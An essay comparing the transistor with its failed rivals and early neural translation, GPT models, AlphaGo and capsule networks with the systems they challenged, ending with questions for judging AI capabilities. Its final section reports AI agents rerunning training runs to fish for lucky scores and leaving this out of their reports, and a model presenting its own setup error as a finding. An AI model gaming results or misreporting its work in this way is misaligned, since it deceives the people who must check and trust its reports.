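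**Gallium arsenide.** This challenger to silicon was also a transistor, made from a different crystal. Electrons move several times more readily through gallium arsenide than through silicon, so engineers hoped it would make computers faster. IBM included it in the 1983 comparison that ended the Josephson program. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray built the Cray-3 from gallium arsenide chips, and his company delivered one machine before it went bankrupt in 1995. The material is brittle and expensive, and like germanium it has no natural oxide as good as silicon's, so manufacturers could not simply copy the planar process. It still found a large market in the radio circuits of mobile phones.

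### What separated the winner from the losers

Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, gives the most specific answer in *Component Variability as a Limit in Digital Electronics* (2007). No two parts are identical, and a computer passes its results through thousands of steps. Unless something corrects the signal at each step, small errors build up until a 0 looks like a 1. A transistor corrects the signal by connecting its output to either the power supply or ground. The output voltage then comes from the supply and hardly depends on the particular transistor. Even if the input is 10 or 20 percent off, the output returns to its proper value. Both transistors and vacuum tubes have the high gain this requires, meaning that a small change at the input turns the connection fully on or off.

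Tunnel diodes did not go on to matter in computing. To switch one, the circuit holds it just below its peak current, and an input pulse pushes it over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every diode had a peak of 10 milliamperes and sent out 6 milliamperes when it switched. The circuit could hold each diode at 9.5, so an input slightly above 0.5 would be enough, and one diode could switch eleven others. But Keyes reports that an attempt to make diodes for logic produced peak currents that varied in the ratio of 2 to 3. If the peaks run from 8 to 12 milliamperes, the circuit must hold every diode below 8, or those with the lowest peaks will switch by themselves. An input then has to exceed 4 to switch the diodes with the highest peaks. One diode can now switch only one other, and a computer made this way would not work.

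The current gain of early transistors varied even more, by 4 to 1. In a switching circuit, though, a transistor with four times the necessary gain does the same job as one with just enough. The kind of variation that ruined the tunnel diode was therefore mostly a nuisance for the transistor, at least in digital machines.

Keyes's criterion explains the Josephson junction less neatly. He blamed the same weakness, but Gallagher and colleagues, two of whom had written about the Josephson work from inside IBM, report that the variation between junctions on a chip was down to 10 or 15 percent and that manufacturing was not ultimately the limit. The two accounts partly agree, because Gallagher and colleagues also say that the memory designs had extremely tight margins, which would let small variations do damage. The cryotron is a mixed case because it had gain, but Buck noted that raising the gain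 made it much slower.

Gallium arsenide is the clearest exception, since its transistors had gain and restored signals well but still lost to silicon in computers. A device for digital logic seems to need the ability to restore a signal, but that ability does not guarantee success. The criterion does not apply to bubble memory, because its makers wanted to store bits, not compute with them.

How much room the established technology had to improve explains more of the cases. The transistor competed with the tube, which always needed a heater. Later challengers competed with silicon or magnetic disks, which were getting better every year. If silicon doubled in speed every three years, a challenger that started three times faster and didn't improve would lose its lead in less than five years, and the Josephson program took nineteen.

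This explanation is hard to apply in advance, though it is persuasive in hindsight. Kelly judged correctly in the 1930s that tubes had little room left to improve. In the 1970s, able people at IBM misjudged silicon, including Keyes, who wrote in 1975 that Josephson devices seemed the most likely route to a much larger and faster computer. The 1980 committee found that manufacturers had shrunk silicon circuits further than anyone had hoped without running into crippling heat. Mody quotes Keyes's later remark that such limits "must be discovered by expensive experience".

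The rivals also differed from the transistor in who paid for them. Hearing-aid makers bought early transistors, and their money and complaints helped to improve the device. The cryotron and the Josephson computer depended on research budgets, and no ordinary customer ever bought one. Having some customers was not enough for tunnel diodes, which sold to makers of microwave equipment, or for bubble memories, which went into video games and machine-tool controllers. Those markets stayed small, and neither device improved enough to reach a larger one before its competitors did.

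These answers are tentative because they rest on only one winner and five losers. If a trait has an even chance of being present in each of the six devices, the chance that only the transistor has it or only the transistor lacks it is 1 in 32. Someone who considers twenty unrelated traits therefore has a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly by coincidence. Larger surveys exist, such as the study of 77 business histories that tested Christensen's theory, but its cases also came from a theorist's own books.

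Keyes's criterion deserves more trust than such a pattern because it includes a mechanism that engineers can check in a circuit. It has also held up since 2007, and digital computers still run on transistors. More cases support the claim that an improving incumbent matters, but the argument for it is looser. The claim that early customers matter has even weaker support.

The count also depends on how failure is defined. Josephson junctions became the basis of extremely sensitive magnetic detectors, which doctors have used in epilepsy research, and engineers now use the junctions in quantum computers. The charge-coupled device, which Bell Labs developed as a memory, lost to magnetic disks and then transformed photography as a light sensor. Its inventors shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Computer History Museum's *1977* lists the device with ten other forgotten memories, some of which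 served for years in specialized equipment. Poor first versions succeed fairly often if any lasting use counts as success, but none of the five rivals took over from an established technology across an industry, as the transistor did.

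## AI methods that began behind the systems they replaced

Several AI methods started out worse than the systems they competed with. Some replaced those systems within a few years, and others never got past small tests. Machine translation has the clearest record, because researchers scored old and new methods on the same sentences year after year.

### Machine translation in 2014

Phrase-based programs then dominated translation. They counted how often phrases appeared as translations of each other in millions of human-translated sentences. They split a new sentence into words and phrases, translated these largely independently, and used a separate model of the target language to choose wording that sounded natural. Engineers built and tuned these parts one by one.

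Neural machine translation uses one neural network, a mathematical model with millions of adjustable numbers, for the entire translation. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the network's output comes close to human translations. In the 2014 design, an encoder condensed the sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder generated the translation from that list one word at a time.

*On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) compared a neural network with Moses, a standard phrase-based program, on news translated from English into French. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short word sequences it shares with a human one, the network scored 13.92 and Moses 33.30. The network's clear advantage was that it needed only 500 megabytes of memory, while phrase-based systems often needed tens of gigabytes.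 Its French could be fluent but badly wrong. It translated a sentence about keeping licensed marijuana businesses away from schools as one about balancing children's rights within the limits of a blood-collection company.

Cho and colleagues suspected two causes. The network's vocabulary included only the 30,000 most common words in each language, and it had to represent every sentence, however long, as a list of numbers of the same length. They therefore scored the easier sentences separately.

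| Test sentences | Neural network | Moses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.92 | 33.30 | 19.4 |
| No unknown words | 23.45 | 35.63 | 12.2 |
| 10 to 20 words long | 20.99 | 32.00 | 11.0 |
| 10 to 20 words long, no unknown words | 27.03 | 35.40 | 8.4 |

Moses scored higher than the network in every comparison, but its lead shrank by more than half on short sentences with familiar words. The network's two main faults, its trouble with long sentences and with unfamiliar words, were specific problems that researchers could work on, as moisture was for early transistors.

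Other researchers had partial remedies that same month. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained much larger networks for about ten days on eight graphics processors. One network scored 30.59. Five together scored 34.81, which was higher than Moses but below the year's best system, at 37.0. Part of the gain came from feeding in the source sentence backwards, which put its first words close to the first words of the translation and raised the score by almost five points. The researchers said they could not fully explain why this helped so much.

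*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) offered a more lasting remedy, called attention. The encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each word, and the decoder selects which lists to use at each step, so a long sentence no longer has to fit into one list. The paper reported no loss of quality even on sentences of 50 words or more. The network scored 28.45 on all sentences. On those with only familiar words it scored 36.15, slightly above the 35.63 of Moses, which had also learned from 418 million words of extra French text.

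Neural networks were useful as parts of older systems before they could replace them. Sutskever and colleagues used neural networks to help choose among the 1,000 best translations of each sentence produced by Moses, a statistical translation system. This raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 33.3 to 36.5. Hearing-aid makers did something similar in 1952, when they used one transistor alongside vacuum tubes.

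### How neural translation took over

In his 2016 slides *Neural Machine Translation*, Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh plotted his university's BLEU scores on one English-to-German test for four consecutive years. Syntax-based systems are statistical systems that also use grammatical structure.

| Method | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
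| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 |

The neural method went from last to first in a year, gaining 5.8 points while the phrase-based one gained 0.7. The 2015 neural system came from the University of Montreal and the 2016 one from Edinburgh, so some of the gain may reflect the change of team. But in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) measured gains of 4.3 to 11.2 points over their own baseline, depending on the languages.

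Two of their techniques addressed known faults in neural systems. They split rare words into smaller pieces, so the network could build words it had never learned whole. They also ran ordinary news text through a translator working in the opposite direction to create extra sentence pairs for training. This let neural systems learn from untranslated text, as phrase-based systems always could.

WMT, the main annual translation contest, also asked people to judge the entries. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports that in 2016 neural systems significantly outperformed phrase-based ones in 8 of the 9 language directions in which they competed. The study's own annotators counted 54 percent fewer errors in a neural system's output than in a phrase-based system's. Human judgment mattered because BLEU can misrank systems of different kinds.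 Sennrich's slides show that, for English to Russian, judges ranked a system built on hand-written rules first with a BLEU score of 22.3, ahead of systems that scored 26.

Google had run its translation service on phrase-based methods for ten years. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, gave three reasons why neural systems had been less accurate in practice: they were slow to train and run, they handled rare words badly, and they sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. Google's engineers split words into pieces, as the Edinburgh group had done, and penalized candidate translations that skipped words. They also built a deeper network, with eight layers in each half, and ran it on chips Google had designed for neural networks.

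Google's resulting system scored 38.95 on the English-to-French test, on which the network of Cho and colleagues had scored 13.92 two years earlier, though the two systems differed in size, design and training data. In side-by-side comparisons, people found about 60 percent fewer errors in its translations than in those of Google's phrase-based system. These comparisons used isolated, simple sentences, which suited the new system.

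On 27 September 2016 Google switched all its Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day, to the neural system. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, warned that it still dropped words, mistranslated names and translated each sentence without using the rest of the page. Speed had also been a serious obstacle, but the team cut the time per sentence from 10 seconds to 0.2 in two months, according to the slides for *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017). The launch took 13.5 months, though Google had expected it to take three years. By August 2017 the new system covered 97 languages. Stahlberg (2019), reviewing the field in *Neural Machine Translation*, wrote that the statistical approach had "largely been superseded". That was about five years after the score of 13.92, whereas transistors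 took twelve years to replace tubes in most new computers. Translation software needs no factory, and Google could send a better version to every user at once.

### Six weaknesses of the winner

Neural translation still had serious faults while it was taking over. Koehn and Knowles measured these faults by comparing neural systems with Moses in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (June 2017).

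Neural translation did worst on unfamiliar subjects. When Koehn and Knowles trained a neural system and the phrase-based system Moses on medical texts and tested them on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 and Moses 10.2. The neural errors were also harder to notice. A neural system trained on software manuals translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused", while a phrase-based system trained on medical texts left two words in German. A reader can see that the second translation failed but could mistake the first for a correct one.

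The neural system also needed far more data. When both systems were trained on about 377,000 words of English and Spanish, it scored 1.6 and Moses scored 16.4. It matched Moses at roughly 15 million words, and with all 386 million words it scored 31.1 to Moses's 28.4. Between 24 million and 386 million words, the neural system gained an average of about 1.35 points each time the data doubled, and Moses gained about 0.9. Even with a language model built from 2 billion further words, Moses reached only 30.4.

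Three of the other weaknesses were milder:

- Neural translations became worse than those of Moses on sentences of more than about 60 word pieces, and above 80 they came out about 14 percent too short.
- Searching more widely for the most probable translation made the results worse beyond a certain point, mainly because the translations became shorter. In phrase-based systems a wider search normally helps.
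- Attention did not always show which source word a translated word came from. In one German-to-English system it agreed with a standard alignment program for only 15 percent of words, against 73 to 78 percent in five other systems.

The sixth supposed weakness, rare words, turned out to be only partly real. The neural system correctly translated 60 percent of words that were absent from its training data, compared with 53 percent for Moses. But it dropped more words, 5.9 percent to Moses's 3.5 percent, and sometimes produced an unrelated word, such as "stabbed" for a German verb that means to surround someone.

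How much these faults mattered depended on the user, as with tubes and transistors. Google had so much English–French text that it trained on only 15 percent of it, so the method's need for data was little problem there. In a US Defense Department research program on languages with little translated text, neural systems did poorly. Those with the most computers and text could use the new method best, and they paid for its improvement.

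### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The next method started much further behind. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word in a text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, trained on about 8 million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford and colleagues tested it on tasks it had not been trained to do. To get a translation, they gave it a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, then a new English sentence and an equals sign, and let it continue the text.

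GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system that had learned without translated sentences scored 33.5. It correctly answered 4.1 percent of the factual questions in a set called Natural Questions, compared with 30 to 50 percent for specialized systems that searched documents. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

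Two results in the same paper were more promising. GPT-2's score of 11.5 for translating French into English was surprisingly high, because OpenAI had removed non-English pages from the training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 also answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as a version with about a thirteenth as many parameters.

OpenAI followed GPT-2 in 2020 with GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), both with a plain request and with a few dozen examples in the prompt.

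| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, request only | GPT-3, with examples | Best specialized system listed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Natural Questions (percent correct) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

When given examples, GPT-3 translated into French about as well as Moses had in 2014. It beat the listed record from French into English, but Brown and colleagues doubted that the record was strong. Specialized systems remained clearly ahead on the other two tests. GPT-3's advantage was that one model could attempt all of these tasks, and users could give it a new one by describing it. Each benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems, covered only one task, so none measured this advantage.

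By 2025 general models led in translation as well. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems evaluated in the annual contest, most of which used language models in some form. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs. A specialized system came first in nearly every automatic ranking, but human judges placed it considerably lower, so the old problem with automatic scores remained. Specialist terminology and unusual input still caused errors, a problem similar to the first weakness on Koehn and Knowles's list.

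In 2026 language models also do much of the judging. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry in which a language model writes several versions of each translation, each meant to refine the earlier ones. Language models then compare the versions in pairs and vote for the best. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes the 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the top systems and the 2026 test as significantly harder. Cohere graded its model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because older automatic measures no longer agree well with human judges.

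### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

A strong result can mislead as much as a weak one about how useful a technology will be. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but its technology proved useful for little besides chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of the board game Go. Many commentators argued that AlphaGo's win mattered more than Deep Blue's, because Go is harder for computers or because experts had not expected a program to win for another ten years.

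In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen asked whether the advances behind AlphaGo would have broader uses, and thought others were asking the wrong question. He answered his own by comparing how AlphaGo and the chess program Deep Blue worked.

Both systems searched through possible moves and countermoves, and both needed a way to judge how good a position was. Deep Blue's programmers wrote a formula by hand that combined more than 8,000 factors. One was how much a pawn restricts the rook behind it when the pawn could leave the file by capturing. The formula doesn't help with any other problem. Nobody had managed to write such a formula for Go, because strong players rely on impressions such as "good shape".

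AlphaGo learned its judgment from examples. A neural network first studied 150,000 games between good human players until it could predict their moves. It then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its parameters to win more often. To guide its search, AlphaGo estimated who was winning from a given position by having the network play against itself from there. Only the games themselves are specific to Go. Nielsen pointed out that DeepMind had already used a similar approach to learn 49 Atari video games, and that other researchers had used networks to copy the style of a painting onto a photograph. He concluded that AlphaGo was the leading edge of something important and that the win itself was not the breakthrough.

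AlphaGo also contained some hand-made Go features, and some of its superiority came from greater computing power. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than had been reported for any earlier Go program. But DeepMind soon removed the hand-made features. In 2017 its program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules and self-play alone, and beat the strongest existing programs in all three.

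Nielsen's main prediction was right. Google launched neural translation six months later. Translation networks were older than AlphaGo, so they support his broader claim about learned judgment more than any claim about AlphaGo's particular design. Only some of his caveats have held up. He listed the need for many human examples as a limitation, but within two years AlphaZero learned without any. He also warned that "intuition" covers many different abilities and that success at one need not carry over to the rest. GPT-3 supported this warning, doing well at some language tasks and hardly better than chance at others.

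He ended by asking whether computers might soon capture the judgment that goes into writing mathematical proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reported that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), a specialist who had spent years on the problem said the proof uses a completely new construction.

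Nielsen could ask a good question about AlphaGo because its inventors had published how it worked. Someone who saw only the match results could not have told the two victories over human champions apart.

### Capsule networks

Capsule networks never overtook established methods, even though they were based on an appealing idea, had a few early wins and were invented by Geoffrey Hinton, who was already one of the best-known researchers in neural networks. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced the first working version in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017).

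In an ordinary image-recognition network, each unit produces a single number representing roughly how strongly a feature is present. A capsule produces several numbers, which can also describe the feature's position, size and angle. The network is supposed to use them to assemble objects from parts. A capsule for a nose and one for a mouth each predict where the face should be, and if the predictions agree, both send their output to the capsule for that face. The result would be a parse tree of parts and wholes for every image. Ordinary networks need many examples to recognize an object from a new angle, and a network that represented how parts fit together should need fewer.

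Capsule networks did better than ordinary networks on one early test and much worse on another. Researchers trained a network of each kind on handwritten digits until their scores matched, then tested both on distorted digits. The capsule network got 79 percent right and the ordinary one 66 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6 percent, several times that of the best ordinary networks. Sabour and colleagues noted that ordinary networks had made about as many errors when researchers first tried them on CIFAR-10. They expected that capsules would need many more small insights to beat a highly developed technology.

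Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, reported that despite major efforts nobody had made capsule networks work on data sets of a more reasonable size. They looked for the parse trees that the networks were designed to form and did not find them. The networks did well on small tests without forming these trees, so a larger network had no special ability to build on. They concluded that capsule networks most likely cannot go beyond toy examples.

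*Vanishing Activations* (2023) was more hopeful. It confirmed that accuracy stops improving and eventually falls as researchers add layers, but suggested that the cause might be capsules that fail to switch on, a fault that might be repairable. It also noted that capsule networks still held the record on small tests of unseen viewpoints. The two papers disagree about whether the networks lack their central idea or are only prevented from using it. Six years after the first capsule network paper, the networks led on the same narrow measure as at the start, and no practical use depended on that lead.

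The 2014 translation paper by Cho and colleagues includes a smaller failure. They tested a second network, which combined neighboring words step by step and learned something like grammatical structure without being taught it. It scored 9.97, against 13.92 for their main network. Koehn and Knowles reported in 2017 that practically all recent work used the attention-based design. Cho and colleagues' second network and the capsule network were both attempts to build in the kind of structure that people see in sentences and images, but simpler networks with more data did better.

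### Signs that were visible early

Leading on a neglected measure did not separate the methods that succeeded from those that didn't. Neural translation used less memory and GPT-2 handled a wider range of tasks, but capsule networks, which did not catch on, were also better at recognizing objects from unseen viewpoints. Having a reasonable explanation for poor early scores did not separate them either, because Sabour and colleagues had one for capsule networks.

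How quickly the explanations led to better scores was a better guide. In September 2014, Cho and colleagues blamed poor translations on long sentences and unknown words. Attention dealt with the first problem that same month, and word pieces had largely dealt with the second by 2016. The improvement was visible in the yearly scores. Capsule researchers also identified a fault early, but they worked on it for about five years without improving the result on larger images. An observer would have needed perhaps two years to see the difference, and most users did not have to choose until after that.

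Improvement with size was another sign, and a quicker one to check, because a researcher can train the same design at several sizes in a few weeks. Sutskever and colleagues found in 2014 that each extra layer cut their network's uncertainty about the next word by nearly 10 percent, and Radford and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPT-2 in 2019. Capsule networks got worse with more layers. But this sign can mislead, as Google's engineers found in 2016, when their translation networks also worked poorly beyond eight layers until they added connections that let each layer's input skip past it. Anyone who had judged translation networks by that limit alone would have given up too early. *Vanishing Activations* expressed hope for a similar repair to capsule networks.

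As early as 2014, adding a neural network to Moses, a statistical translation system, improved it immediately. Capsule networks brought no similar improvement to existing systems. GPT-2 didn't improve any specialized translator either, yet later models in its line replaced them. Improving an existing system therefore seems to be good evidence that a new method will succeed, but a method that doesn't may still do so.

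Other differences are clear only in hindsight. The table of Edinburgh's scores shows phrase-based translation nearly at a standstill, but syntax-based translation gained almost two points in 2015, so a reader that year could have taken it for the successor. Nobody in 2019 could be sure that models would keep improving up to 100 times the size of GPT-2, and finding out meant spending millions of dollars to train one. Comparing capsules with the first ordinary image networks was reasonable in 2017, since both had started at about 10 percent error. Only the later experiments showed that the two methods were not at the same stage.

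## How to judge a new AI capability early

People usually have to decide whether to plan for a new AI capability while it is still unreliable, narrow or expensive. The history of the transistor and its failed rivals suggests five questions. Are the capability's faults inherent in how it works, like the tube's need for a heater, or defects in execution, like moisture in early transistors? How fast is it improving, and why? Does any buyer already prefer it? Can it do something the incumbent cannot do at all? Does the technique work on other problems? A good answer to one question is not enough. Josephson junctions improved very quickly and tunnel diodes found buyers, but silicon beat both. AI researchers can now measure something relevant to each question.

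### Faults of principle or of execution

Engineers knew from physics that an ordinary vacuum tube needed a hot cathode. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting which of a neural network's faults will last. A practical substitute is to give the model more tries, longer reasoning or better training and see whether a given fault shrinks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. There are 136 basic questions, each with three close variants. The researchers kept a basic question only if at least three of four people had answered it correctly. They ran 18 models six times on every version, then calculated the chance that a model is right on a single try and the chance that it is right on all of 16 tries, four on each version.

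| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

The best five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. If errors were random, a model with a 97.8 percent success rate would score 70 percent on that measure (0.978 to the power 16). GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

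The occasional misses look like mistakes in execution, since the model can evidently find the answer. Even the consistent misses are rarely evidence that the model lacks the ability. When one of the best 12 models failed any version in a group of four, it usually failed only one and got the other three right every time.

Longer reasoning helped with some faults much more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score on the strict measure fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on questions about pictures. Visual errors made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. A newer model did much better on the picture questions: GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 percent, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2 percent. Poor vision therefore does not appear to be a built-in limit, as the heated cathode was for vacuum tubes.

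The research organization Epoch AI found a stronger candidate for a fault of principle when it had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Scores rose modestly over a year, but only because newer models started higher. Epoch AI found no evidence that newer models were better at learning during play. This may only mean that few people had worked on the problem.

### How fast, and why

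Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The price of silicon transistors fell 21-fold between 1957 and 1965, a rate at which a 13-fold drop takes almost seven years.

Price declines vary widely around the average. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a different one. These figures are for the cost of reaching a score, which may not be the cost of doing a job equally well. Companies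 sometimes train models to a benchmark, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

Another common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year.

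Low scores are easy to misread when progress comes in doublings. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, blames some of his mistakes on treating a rise from 10 to 20 percent as much bigger than a rise from 2 to 4 percent, when both are one doubling. The Remote Labor Index, for example, is a benchmark of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best AI system completed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026. That is nearly three doublings, and fewer than three more would reach 100 percent, although the last projects may be much harder than the first.

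The reason for the improvement matters as much as the rate, because it indicates where improvement will continue. Much of the recent gain comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This is easiest when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks exist, but warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Transistor engineers knew from the square law that a thinner base would be faster. The equivalent rule for AI today is weaker, but it predicts fast progress wherever somebody can write an automatic check.

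### Whether any buyer already prefers it

Revenue is a better sign than surveys because customers have to spend money. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual pace partway through 2026 (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). But total revenue doesn't show which uses customers are paying for, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

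A small calculation helps to predict them. Suppose a person needs h minutes to do a task and c minutes to check an AI's attempt, and that the attempt is good with probability p. If a bad attempt means starting again, the expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)h. This is less than h whenever

p > c ÷ h

If a task takes a person an hour and checking the AI's work takes ten minutes, an AI that succeeds one time in five is already worth trying. If checking takes fifty minutes, the AI has to succeed five times in six. The foothold market for an unreliable AI can therefore be work where errors are quick to spot, such as programming, where people can run tests on the code.

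Epoch AI has become a small buyer of this kind. Hong and colleagues gave six models tasks from the organization's daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements, which Hong and colleagues still consider a failure because they would have sent every one of those results back to a human employee. But they had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

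### What people cannot do at any price

Most AI capabilities compete with people, who most clearly cannot match them on volume. At four hundredths of a cent each, AI answers to a million science questions cost $400. A person who took ten minutes over each question would need about 80 working years. Wallace made the same argument about computers, that the important uses are those that need thousands of devices.

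Benchmarks are bad at finding such uses, because their makers usually choose tasks that people have already completed. METR's time horizon, for example, requires knowing how long each task takes a human. The clearest evidence comes from problems that nobody had solved. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years, and that it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Human mathematicians had not solved the Millennium problem despite a $1 million prize offered since 2000. Mathematics also suits an unreliable solver, because one correct proof is enough.

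### Whether the technique transfers

Unlike Deep Blue's hand-written formula, which was useless outside chess, AlphaGo's way of learning could be applied to other problems. The comparable test for today's models is whether gains on tasks that can be checked automatically carry over to tasks that need judgment.

METR ran such a comparison in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR had them design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

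How difficult people find a task is a poor guide to whether a technique will extend to it. Across the subjects in Humanity's First Exam, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was one of the easiest subjects for people and one of the models' weakest. Expecting a model to count objects well because it can prove theorems assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people.

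### AI agents doing AI research

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a computer's command line. AI companies want agents that can do AI research. If such agents improved their own successors, every other capability might arrive sooner. Researchers have tested this idea repeatedly in 2026, and the results look weak.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor. Each model had to invent a method for refining a language model after its initial training, and the method had to beat a strong existing one. The paper compares the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35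 percent of the human technique's gain, but it slowed training, and correcting for time reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until luck produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention them in its own. This raises c in the buyer's calculation, because somebody has to check everything.

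In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. According to R&D World, the reviewers gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and one reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". A second model, working with different software, failed in similar ways.

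Some evidence suggests that these are faults of execution rather than principle. Newer models had probably learned the human technique from their training data but still did not fully match it, so having the idea was not the only obstacle. Execution tends to improve with practice. Mistakes of interpretation are more worrying because programs cannot easily check them, which makes it hard to train a model to do better. In one of Epoch AI's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for its test subjects too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the subjects.

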